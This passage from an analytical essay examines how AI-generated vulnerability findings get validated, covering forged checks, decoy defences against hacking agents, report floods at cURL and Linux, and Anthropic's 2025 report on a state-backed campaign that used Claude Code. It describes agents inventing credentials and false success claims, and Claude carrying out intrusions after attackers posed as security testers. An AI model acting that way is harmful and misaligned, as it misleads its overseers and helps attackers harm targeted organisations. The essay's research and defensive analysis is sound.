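According to *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), a vulnerability report can bias a judge, because an invented detail looks like a real one unless someone checks it against the program. The paper's system therefore runs a demonstration of the flaw when possible. Otherwise, it lists the unproven conditions and draws a more cautious conclusion.

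The best evidence in favour of model judges comes from *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to demonstrate flaws in large programs. On one set of runs with 106 real successes, the judge did far better than a strict rule:

| Grader | Successes reported | Correct | Wrong | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 52 | 50 | 2 | 56 |
| Model judge | 102 | 99 | 3 | 7 |

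The rule also missed all seven cases that the judge missed. The agents' demonstrations had to crash a program, so the judge had concrete evidence to examine. Judging is harder when the only evidence is a persuasive report, which may explain much of the difference between SEC-bench Pro and the bug-hunting bot.

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to validate them. This is sensible, but models from different developers may still share many of the same mistakes. Fujiyama and Shamim found that models from the same family agreed with each other only slightly more often than unrelated models did. Adding judges did not reliably help either. The best single judge confirmed 97% of the findings that the rules had confirmed, while a majority vote of six judges confirmed 55%. These judges were all fairly small models with public weights,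 so today's leading models may behave differently.

Dolan-Gavitt suggested that models may one day validate their own findings, noting that they had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by checking their own proofs.

### Replies that the target controls

The target so far has been passive, but Fujiyama and Shamim studied whether someone who controls its replies could make a validator confirm a flaw that does not exist. They examined the 15 rule-based checks in one automated testing system and forged confirmations from nine. The number of rules in a check did not affect whether it could be forged. All nine based their result on something the target had sent.

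One of the nine was a timing check, which the target could satisfy by waiting before it replied. XBOW's pair of pauses would be harder to forge because the target would have to recognise each request and pause for the right length of time, but the evidence still comes from the target. In a further set of 16 checks, the researchers forged one by adding a line break to the target's reply. That check decides whether a Windows network login succeeded.

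The six checks that held out relied on a secret the tester generated, a callback, or a value the tester wrote to the server and later read back through a separate request. Few existing tools work this way. Of 12,203 checks that volunteers have written for a public scanner, 95.8% use only what the scanned machine returns.

Model judges were harder to fool than simple rules. An attacker typically needed to control about half of a reply (roughly 157 characters) to mislead a judge, but only 2% (roughly six characters) to mislead a rule. Accepting a finding when either the rule or the judges confirmed it combined the weaknesses of both, and forgeries succeeded 99% of the time.

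As a remedy, Fujiyama and Shamim required either evidence the target could not have written or agreement between two separate checks. The forgery rate then fell from 97% to 0%, but the system confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings it had originally accepted. Adding a third verdict, "escalate", stopped it from discarding the rest. They emphasise that the system escalated none of the harmless, unaltered evidence, but by their own figures it would send about 32 of the 39 original findings to a person.

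These checks are reliable only if the forger does not own the machine under test. The test sends that machine the callback address and the tester's secret, so its owner could make it contact the address or repeat the secret at any time, and could fake all of the scanner's checks this way. An authorised tester can usually assume that the client is not trying to deceive it, but an intruder cannot assume this about the machine's owner.

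### Decoys and planted credentials

Defenders can also mislead an agent without forging the result, by letting a real attack succeed against a copy of the target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model read a web application's code in advance and plan fake pages, files and credentials. A router monitored each visitor. Once a visitor used the bait or sent a recognisable attack, the router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

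A defence that diverts attackers to a copy of the application was tested against ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies used in 2026. Without the defence, ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications. With either version of the defence, it broke into none of those 40 applications or 20 new ones. Yet in 61 of the 120 defended tasks, its attack worked on the copy. A validator that repeated the attack through the same connection would have reached the same copy and wrongly confirmed a break-in.

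ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working attack. In five reports, it identified one item as a decoy but still presented another planted secret as real. In one of these, it tried to log in with a leaked administrator password, failed, and correctly called the password a decoy. It then reported a secret key from the same file as real, though it could not test the key in the same way.

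Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 defended runs. Roh and colleagues told both agents to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but asked only Opus to note any decoys it saw. The agents also used different scaffolds, and the study recorded their answers differently. The result shows that an agent can avoid this error, but not which of these differences made it possible.

Some decoys remain convincing even when an agent tests them repeatedly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, first tried 13 fixed decoys against four models, which broke into as many applications as they did without any defence. The agents ignored some of the decoys and dropped others after one or two quick checks. The researchers then built a system that invents new files, accounts and services as the agent explores, and records them so that later answers agree with earlier ones. Agents claimed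 724 times that they had completed the task, but 648 of those claims rested on evidence from the decoy, and no agent broke into a real application.

Testing a credential by logging in also sets off an alarm if the credential is bait. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) replaced a leaked key with a planted one, and a small model used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions. Each time, the system blocked the agent for 15 minutes, even if it also held a valid key. During the block, the valid key would fail too, so an attacker's validator would reject a true claim. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent ignored the correct key it had been given, used the bait key and also lost its access.

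Attackers can teach their agents to look for decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an agent a list of known signs of decoys and how to interpret them. It then identified 97% of the decoys, up from 19%, and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7% of the time. Without the list, the agent had collected nearly the same evidence but usually failed to see what it meant. These were widely used decoys with published weaknesses. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this agent against AgentSnare, 236 of its 304 claims of success still rested on decoy evidence.

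An authorised tester has a simpler defence, because the client can plant a flag on the real machine and keep a record of it. In a test on 20 of Roh and colleagues' applications, the grader on the real application always accepted that application's secret and never accepted the copy's. An intruder has no such record and has to look for inconsistencies. ARTEX did this in one run, when a page returned the same secret for every request, including one for a connection that should have failed.

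## How much human checking is needed and who pays for it

Validators leave some claims for a person to settle, such as whether a downloaded table contains real names. The cost of that human review depends on how long each check takes, how many claims there are and how many of them are true. If checking one claim takes *t* minutes and the agent's precision is *p*, then:

review time per true finding = *t* ÷ *p*

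Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check each claim. The better version of ARTEMIS had 82% precision, so each true finding would take about 37 minutes of review, including 7 minutes spent on false claims. The other version had 55% precision, so each true finding would take about 55 minutes. Even if the better version were never wrong, checking everything it reported would still take 30 minutes per finding, so improving its accuracy could save at most 7 minutes.

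The total work is the number of reports multiplied by *t*, and precision does not affect it:

| Reports | Precision | Review time per true finding | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55 minutes | 50 hours |
| 100 | 82% | 37 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 95% | 32 minutes | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 99% | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours |

The last row is about two and a half years of work for one person, although only one report in a hundred is false.

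In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg of the cURL project cites an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code. According to the security company Contrast Security, the scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in wages, or about $36 per finding. The 30 minutes looks like a round estimate, but even at three minutes per finding, review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

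The formula also assumes that true and false claims take equally long to check. Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take more time. Suppose a reviewer can dismiss a false claim in 5 minutes but needs two hours to confirm a true one. A hundred reports at 55% precision would take about 114 hours, and a hundred at 95% would take about 190. The more accurate agent creates more work for the reviewer, but the extra time is spent confirming real flaws.

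### What security testers report

In *AI pentesting in 2026*, Pentest-Tools.com (2026) surveyed people who do this checking. On 17 and 18 June 2026, 158 security practitioners, all screened for using AI-assisted tools, answered its online questionnaire. Security engineers (23%) and IT managers (22%) were the largest groups, while penetration testers and people in similar roles made up 18%.

Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 87.8% had encountered some that needed "significant manual validation". ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* rounds this to nine in ten. The detailed answers are less dramatic:

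| Share of AI findings that needed significant manual validation | Respondents | Share of the 147 |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter | 39 | 26.5% |
| Between 5% and 25% | 90 | 61.2% |
| Neither of these answers | 18 | 12.2% |

If the last group rarely or never had the problem, at most a quarter of findings needed heavy checking for nearly three-quarters of respondents. A finding that needs validation isn't necessarily false, since a real flaw may take an afternoon to reproduce. The survey therefore can't measure how often AI tools make false claims. It also isn't mainly about autonomous agents, because 74% of respondents used AI to scan for flaws but only 37% to exploit them.

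Pentest-Tools.com sells software for testing and validating vulnerabilities, so it benefits if buyers worry about unchecked AI findings. Still, when asked about their biggest frustration with AI tools, 51 of 156 respondents named false positives, invented exploits or other fabricated findings. According to the company, teams that catch one fabricated finding then examine the real ones more closely too. If so, a false claim takes up more time than the check that rejects it, because it also raises *t* for later claims.

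The survey also asked whether respondents' teams could handle more than 500 possible vulnerabilities from a single test. About 20% already had a procedure for this, 39% said it would strain the team, and 30% called it unmanageable. Checking 500 findings at 30 minutes each would take one person more than six weeks.

Some reviewers work much faster than that. One respondent described spending two days on 300 findings, of which 250 were duplicates, unexploitable flaws or references to published vulnerabilities that did not exist. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about three minutes per finding, or 19 minutes for each of the 50 worth keeping. Obvious junk seems fairly quick to remove, so convincing false claims probably take longer to check.

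### The cURL bug bounty

The cURL project has published unusually detailed accounts of the burden of handling vulnerability reports. In April 2019, it began paying outsiders who found vulnerabilities, through the HackerOne platform. According to Stenberg's post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. The rest were not all invented, because cURL also counts reports of ordinary bugs as unconfirmed.

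In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg writes that the project was receiving about two reports a week, and that three or four members of its seven-person security team read each one. Each reader spent perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes as much as three hours, so a report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time. With 5% of reports valid, that works out to 30 to 240 hours per real vulnerability, probably nearer the lower figure because the longest checks were exceptions. Stenberg works on cURL full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and one bad report could use up all of them.

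Stenberg judged about a fifth of the 2025 reports to be "AI slop", his term for worthless text from a chatbot. In his slides, he analyzes one that named a nonexistent function, described a crash that does not happen and included a made-up session from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. In the abstract for his talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he blames "sloppy humans" for flooding maintainers with such reports.

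These reports are poor evidence about autonomous hacking agents. The people who sent them had apparently pasted a chatbot's answer without testing it. An agent with its own copy of cURL could have run the program and seen that it did not crash. In the same period, cURL's developers were also using AI tools built to analyse code. By May 2026, tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months.

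The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The number of reports fell substantially. The team found GitHub's reporting system unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

The number of reports soon rose again, but their quality was much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Many of the rest described real but harmless bugs. In his weekly update for 11 April, he counted seven reports, one of which described a vulnerability. In the autumn, he wrote that hallucinated reports had practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

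Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement in reports than the end of cURL's rewards, though ending the rewards may have helped. When Stenberg ran an informal poll in April, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, which a change to cURL's rewards would not explain. Money alone does not account for the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne compared cURL with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, and found no similar surge there in the year before cURL ended its bounty.

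The improvement made each real vulnerability cheaper to find but increased the total work. Take the lowest estimate of 1.5 hours per report:

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Hours per confirmed vulnerability | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 30 | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 10 | 10.5 |

The real increase was probably larger, because Stenberg estimated the work at "hours to days per issue" in his October slides. In *The pressure* (2026), posted in May, he says someone has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public warning, while keeping the person who reported it informed. He was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

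The team then refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026. Only one person seems to have ignored the notice. That person wrote to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg did not deal with the message. In *What the bliss taught us*, he calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers recovered and returned to work they enjoyed. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it. cURL's paying customers kept their support during the break, but no other company signed a contract to get the same protection.

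Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The 45 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner went through this public process in November, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them. He found the flaws so trivial that he suggested cURL might reconsider taking part.

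But ignoring AI reports would mean missing some serious flaws. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same scanner reported one of cURL's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

### Accurate reports and duplicates

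Reports to the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have also increased. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says the list received two or three a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the increase, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

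Tarreau also saw something new, which was different people reporting the same bug almost every day. A duplicate can be perfectly accurate and still be useless to its recipient. If *d* people on average report each real flaw, the formula becomes:

review time per distinct flaw = *d* × *t* ÷ *p*

If each check takes 30 minutes, the agent has 90% precision and each flaw is reported four times, the recipient spends 133 minutes per flaw. With an agent that has 55% precision but sends no duplicates, the recipient spends 55 minutes. Recognising a duplicate may take less time than a full check, but only if the recipient can quickly tell that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

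By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was calling the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list…* explains that the list is private, so people cannot see what others have already sent. Maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes made weeks earlier. The project now treats flaws found with AI as public from the start and requires a short report with a tested demonstration. Its new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), adds that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs wrongly labelled as security problems.

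Some projects still receive bad reports. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes an October Linux Foundation survey in which slop affected large projects most and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. But people use "slop" loosely. Stenberg says his critics apply it to anything made with AI, while he no longer uses it for cURL's reports because they are typically accurate. The survey and the cURL posts may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

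### Who bears the cost

The person who runs an AI tool decides how many reports to send, but the recipient has to read them all. A maintainer who skips one might miss a flaw that endangers millions of users. Stenberg writes that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray cURL's users. A company that pays for a penetration test also has to check the findings itself if the testing firm passes them on from its agent unchecked.

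The sender can do the checking instead. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. The rest were not necessarily false, since such a filter would normally also remove duplicates and trivial bugs. XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before sending it to HackerOne. The kernel project shifts some of the work to the sender by requiring a tested demonstration, although an AI tool can now produce one with little effort.

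Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, doubts that outsiders can help much. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that maintainers can run the same models themselves and that the hard part is now deciding which results are real. He writes that a report from someone the maintainer doesn't already trust needs about as much checking as a model's raw output. This fits what happened at cURL, where the team spent hours examining a report that called its five flaws "confirmed". It also suggests why filtering by GitHub and Microsoft, which maintainers have some reason to trust, might save work when an unknown sender's would not.

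Valsorda thinks attackers probably face the same difficulty in sorting real flaws from false ones. They do have to sort them, but they can stop much sooner. Suppose an AI tool produces 100 findings, of which ten are real and useful to an attacker. A maintainer has to check all 100, which takes 50 hours at 30 minutes each. An attacker who needs only one and tries them in random order can expect to find it after:

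(100 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9 attempts

That is less than five hours of work at the same speed. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the flaw is imaginary, but an attacker with other options can move on without finding out, while a maintainer who wrongly rejects a real flaw leaves it for anyone to exploit. An attacker also doesn't have to decide whether something is a vulnerability or just a bug, which was the main disagreement over the 45 reports to cURL.

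| | Maintainer or client | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Must examine | Every report received | Enough claims to find one that works |
| Pays for a false claim with | Staff time | Computing costs, delay and possible exposure |
| After wrongly rejecting a real flaw | Remains vulnerable | Loses one opportunity |
| After confirming a real flaw | Must repair it and warn users | Can use it at once |

An attacker who has a copy of the software can test claims in private, so a false one wastes only time and computing. That lost time matters because the duplicates on the kernel list show that several people now tend to find the same flaw within days. If an attacker takes too long, the maintainers may already have repaired it. Attackers also benefit when defenders are slow. In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 41% of respondents were most concerned about the time between the announcement of a flaw and its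 repair, and another 24% worried that attackers would find the same flaws before a repair was available.

On a live network, failed attempts may also raise an alarm. An attacker who wants one particular organisation's files has fewer findings to choose from and may have to check each one nearly as carefully as the defenders would.

### Checking every claim, a sample or the major steps

A person can supervise an agent without checking everything it claims. Suppose the library's agent makes 200 claims during its test, 95% of them true, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each check. The reviewer could check every claim, check a random sample, or step in only before the agent does something important, such as logging in to the records server.

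| Pattern of review | Checks | Time | False claims left, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 200 | 100 hours | 0, if the reviewer makes no mistakes |
| Random sample of 10% | 20 | 10 hours | About 9 |
| Three major steps | 3 | 1.5 hours | 7 to 10 |

Checking every claim makes sense for a final report, where each false finding would send the client's staff looking for a problem that isn't there. It works poorly during an attack, because the agent has to wait for each check. Reviewers may also become careless after approving dozens of true claims in a row, so the few errors an accurate agent makes could be harder to catch.

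Checking a sample of an agent's claims measures how reliable the agent is but does little to remove its errors. If a reviewer checks 100 claims out of several thousand and finds five false, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. A firm could use that estimate to decide whether to trust a new version of its agent, but not to determine whether the password the agent is about to use is real. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the most serious claims learns little about the others.

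Checking a sample of reports works better when errors cluster. A reviewer who checked one of ARTEMIS's three false Streamlit reports could then have checked the other two.

Having a person approve major steps takes the least time and directs the reviewer's attention to the points where a false claim would do the most damage. A reviewer who checked only claims about passwords and access could have caught all five of the most serious false findings in the university test.

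But a reviewer can approve a step without checking the claim behind it. If the library's agent asks to log in as "backup" and the reviewer considers only whether the contract allows it, the reviewer will approve an invented password as readily as a real one. The result also depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer reading ARTEMIS's account of its failed login would have seen a successful request marked "200 OK", but would have seen an empty login form within seconds of opening the page. A good approval system would therefore show the reviewer the server's reply along with the agent's summary of it.

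Requiring approval at only a few major steps also lets one person supervise several agents. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign used this pattern. If each agent needs three approvals a day and each takes 30 minutes, a reviewer working eight hours can supervise five agents. If the reviewer only glances at the evidence and each approval takes two minutes, the reviewer can supervise 80.

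## What the 2025 espionage campaign showed about false claims

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in September 2025 is the best-known real attack in which an agent's operators had to deal with its false claims. People cite it both as proof that agents can attack on their own and as proof that they still need supervision. They often treat three questions as one: whether the AI acted alone, whether its claims were true, and whether the attacks succeeded. The answers can differ, since an agent could work all night without a person and report only invented passwords, and attacks could succeed against every target under close supervision.

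### How the campaign worked

The group behind the campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators chose the targets and built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold split each attack into small tasks for Claude sub-agents, kept track of progress and collected the results. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

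Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested attacks, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also recorded its findings in files so that another operator could take over or resume the work later. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to reach further machines, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates in its shorter summary that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It puts Claude's share of the tactical work at 80–90%.

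Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. The attackers' identity does not affect whether Claude's claims were true.

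### What Claude got wrong

Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Its two examples are that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The public information is clearly an overstated finding, like the library agent reporting the staff list from the contact page as a leak. The credentials are a less clear case, since a password that doesn't work may be invented, miscopied or out of date.

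Anthropic's other accounts differ slightly. In the summary published alongside the full report, Anthropic says that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials", which implies that it made up at least some of them. The fullest later account is in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's record of a December 2025 hearing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified in writing that the models "frequently hallucinated", and gave as examples false credentials and claims of success when the model had not succeeded. His testimony adds false success claims to the list and describes hallucination as frequent rather than occasional.

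The change may be only loose wording, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell, because Anthropic has published no error rate and no log of any false claim. Its report doesn't give the number of credentials Claude reported or the number that failed. Twenty bad passwords would be a much more serious problem among 30 than among 400. The report also doesn't name the version of Claude, so readers can't compare these errors with those of a later model.

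Other documents that repeat Anthropic's description add no evidence. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) mentioned "fabricated credentials and findings that did not withstand verification", but it was citing Anthropic. Anthropic's wording does not mention invented vulnerabilities, although "fabricated data" could include them.

Anthropic also suggests that other leading models probably behave the same way, but acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. The campaign itself is therefore no evidence about other models. The university test supports the suggestion better, since agents running GPT-5 also reported access they did not have.

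The report does not explain how the false passwords arose. Claude tested stolen credentials against the systems it found, so it should have learned which ones failed. It may have reported some before testing them, or mistaken a refused login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS did. The scaffold also passed results between sub-agents and across sessions that lasted several days, so a password may have changed or lost its "untested" label along the way.

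### Minutes of review for hours of work

According to Anthropic, all claimed results needed careful validation because of the false claims. In *The First Agentic Cyberattack Is Here*, Karpf takes this to mean that the operators checked every result by hand. Graham's testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee supports this reading. Graham said that human operators had to spend more time validating all the results, which limited the operation's effectiveness.

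The two worked examples in Anthropic's report give a different impression. Each sets the time Claude spent beside the time a person spent:

| Example | Claude | Human operator | Human share of the combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

The figures in the last column are not Anthropic's. They come from pairing the shortest review with the shortest run and the longest review with the longest run. Pairing the longest review with the shortest run would raise the human share to about 14%.

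Ten minutes is very little time for careful validation. Against some targets, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and other points of access. A person checking 200 of them in ten minutes would have three seconds for each. In the database example, the operator had up to 20 minutes to review the extracted data, which had taken Claude hours to go through, and approve what to steal.

A single operator would have had time to approve the major steps but not to check every claim thoroughly. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent the next ten days banning accounts. If each of the 30 targets counts as a separate campaign, with four to six decisions that took 2 to 20 minutes each, all the decisions would take between 4 and 60 hours, or at most seven or eight working days. If Claude made 20 important claims about each target and a person spent half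 an hour checking each one, the checking would take 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work.

Automated checks could explain much of the difference. In the first example, the flaw let an outsider make a server fetch addresses, which a callback can confirm. Claude tested the attack through callbacks and wrote a report before the operator looked at anything. The scaffold included separate tools for callbacks and for systematic vulnerability testing. In the second example, Claude began by logging in with stolen credentials, and an invented password would have failed at that point. An operator who received a confirmed callback or a working database session might reasonably need only a few minutes to approve the next step.

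But these checks may not have been independent of Claude. Anthropic writes that the operators directed Claude to analyse the responses and decide whether each flaw was exploitable. If the scaffold relied on Claude's reading of a callback, a misreading would have passed the check. Anthropic does not say whether the group used a fixed rule instead.

Neither check would catch the other error Anthropic reported. A successful login doesn't show whether a document is secret, and neither does a successful download, since the file could be a public price list. Someone had to recognise that the "critical discovery" was already public. That might take an expert a few seconds, or a less expert colleague an afternoon of searching.

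Some of this checking may have happened where Anthropic could not see it. An operator could have tried a password from another computer, searched the web for a supposedly secret document, or asked a colleague who knew the target. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. Those teams would have quickly discovered whether the access was real, and their time would not appear in records of Claude's use. Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it estimated the minutes of human work. If it measured the time between Claude's report and the operator's reply, the figures include the decision to continue but not any later checking.

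The operators may also not have validated everything. Anthropic's phrase describes what the false claims required, and a busy operator may have done less. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave the Wall Street Journal four examples of what the operators typed, which The Verge Today repeats. In two, the operator told Claude to continue or stop, and in another, the operator thanked it for the information. The fourth was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" That operator had noticed something implausible but had not necessarily tested it. Asking the same model to think again is a weak check, and a believable false claim would not have prompted the question.

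The explanation is probably a mix of software that rejected many bad passwords and failed attacks with little effort, people who reviewed what remained before the major steps, and further checking outside Claude. How much each contributed is unknown. This matters because the group could add targets without adding many people if it relied mainly on callbacks and login tests, but not if it relied on hidden manual work.

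### What the 80–90% figure measures

The figure for Claude's share of the work has drawn more criticism than anything else in the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. His scepticism about the attackers' results is understandable, but the figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often that work was right, and an agent could carry out 90% of an attack while getting half of it wrong.

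Anthropic has added to the confusion by describing the figure in several ways. In the full report, it is Claude's share of tactical work, with people supplying 10–20% of "total effort". In the summary, it is a share of the campaign. In Graham's testimony, it is a share of the campaign's tasks, and in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. These measures can differ widely. If a person makes five decisions while an agent runs 995 commands, the agent has performed 99.5% of the actions but may have made none of the most important decisions. In the two worked examples, the human share of the time was also well below 10% unless a long review followed a short run.

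Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It argued that several operations per second is too fast for a person directing each step. It also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Both are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence that the model was making the choices, because an ordinary scanner also works much faster than a person and is not considered autonomous. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

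It is also hard to decide which human work to count. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the system and that people did it. An estimate of how many people the first attack needed should include that work, but an estimate of the effort behind the thirtieth can mostly leave it out, since the group could reuse the scaffold.

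Klein also told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. He called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. Anthropic's summary claims more autonomy, describing an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". CyberScoop goes further than Klein and describes constant human validation, because an illustration of the attack shows at least four points where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work. Four checks in a campaign do not amount to constant validation, though each may have decided what happened next.

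The group's working hours also suggest that Claude did much of its work while somebody was at a desk. Klein said that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that it observed lunch breaks. Anthropic offered these habits as evidence that the operators were in China. But an agent that needed no supervision could have carried on overnight, while one that stopped for approval every few hours would soon have had to wait for the operator to come back. The pattern doesn't prove that Claude needed supervision, because the operators may have chosen to watch the attacks for other reasons.

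Most outside observers now describe the attack as partly autonomous. The policy institute IAPS's memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* calls the agent "semi-autonomous" and says that people moved from operating the attack to supervising it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, said it looked like "a hybrid model", with the AI coordinating the work under human direction. Some sceptics quoted at the time doubted that agents could complete multi-step attacks without human input. The university test, published a few weeks later, makes that doubt difficult to maintain, because ARTEMIS worked for hours on a live network and found real flaws.

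False claims were apparently not the only reason for human involvement. In his written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, Graham lists hallucination and the need for human decisions as separate limitations. Under the second, he says the models still requested approval at the major steps. The campaign therefore shows that this group kept people at those steps, but not whether it needed to.

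### Missing evidence and familiar techniques

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search for the same intruder. He also wrote on LinkedIn, CyberScoop reports, that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders can already detect them. A specialist who writes as djnn complained in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that outsiders could verify very little because Anthropic named neither the tools nor the kinds of information stolen.

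Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers the complaint that defenders received nothing, at least for those with an agreement, but doesn't help outsiders who want to test Anthropic's conclusions.

Public indicators would have done little to settle the dispute about false claims. A list of network addresses might help a company find out whether the group had attacked it, but would not show how many passwords Claude invented. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for information that nobody outside the company had: where the model hallucinated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Even a short sample of Claude's claims,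 with victims' names removed and the result of each check included, would answer more of these questions than the 80–90% figure does.

Anthropic largely agrees with its critics that the campaign's methods were not new, but they disagree about how much that matters. Anthropic's report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Ars Technica compares the advance to Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks that was useful to hackers but didn't make their attacks much more severe. Anthropic bases its case for the campaign's significance on speed and labour. Familiar tools would make the agent's claims easier to check, because experienced operators know what a genuine result from them looks like.

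Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, so both sides had an interest. According to the same article, Anthropic's security chief claimed in 2024 that its Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan examined the published example and pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. That episode is a reason to want evidence when an AI company describes its model's hacking skills. It gives less reason to doubt the passage about Claude's errors, because that passage does not flatter the product, although it does offer some reassurance that fully autonomous attacks had not arrived.

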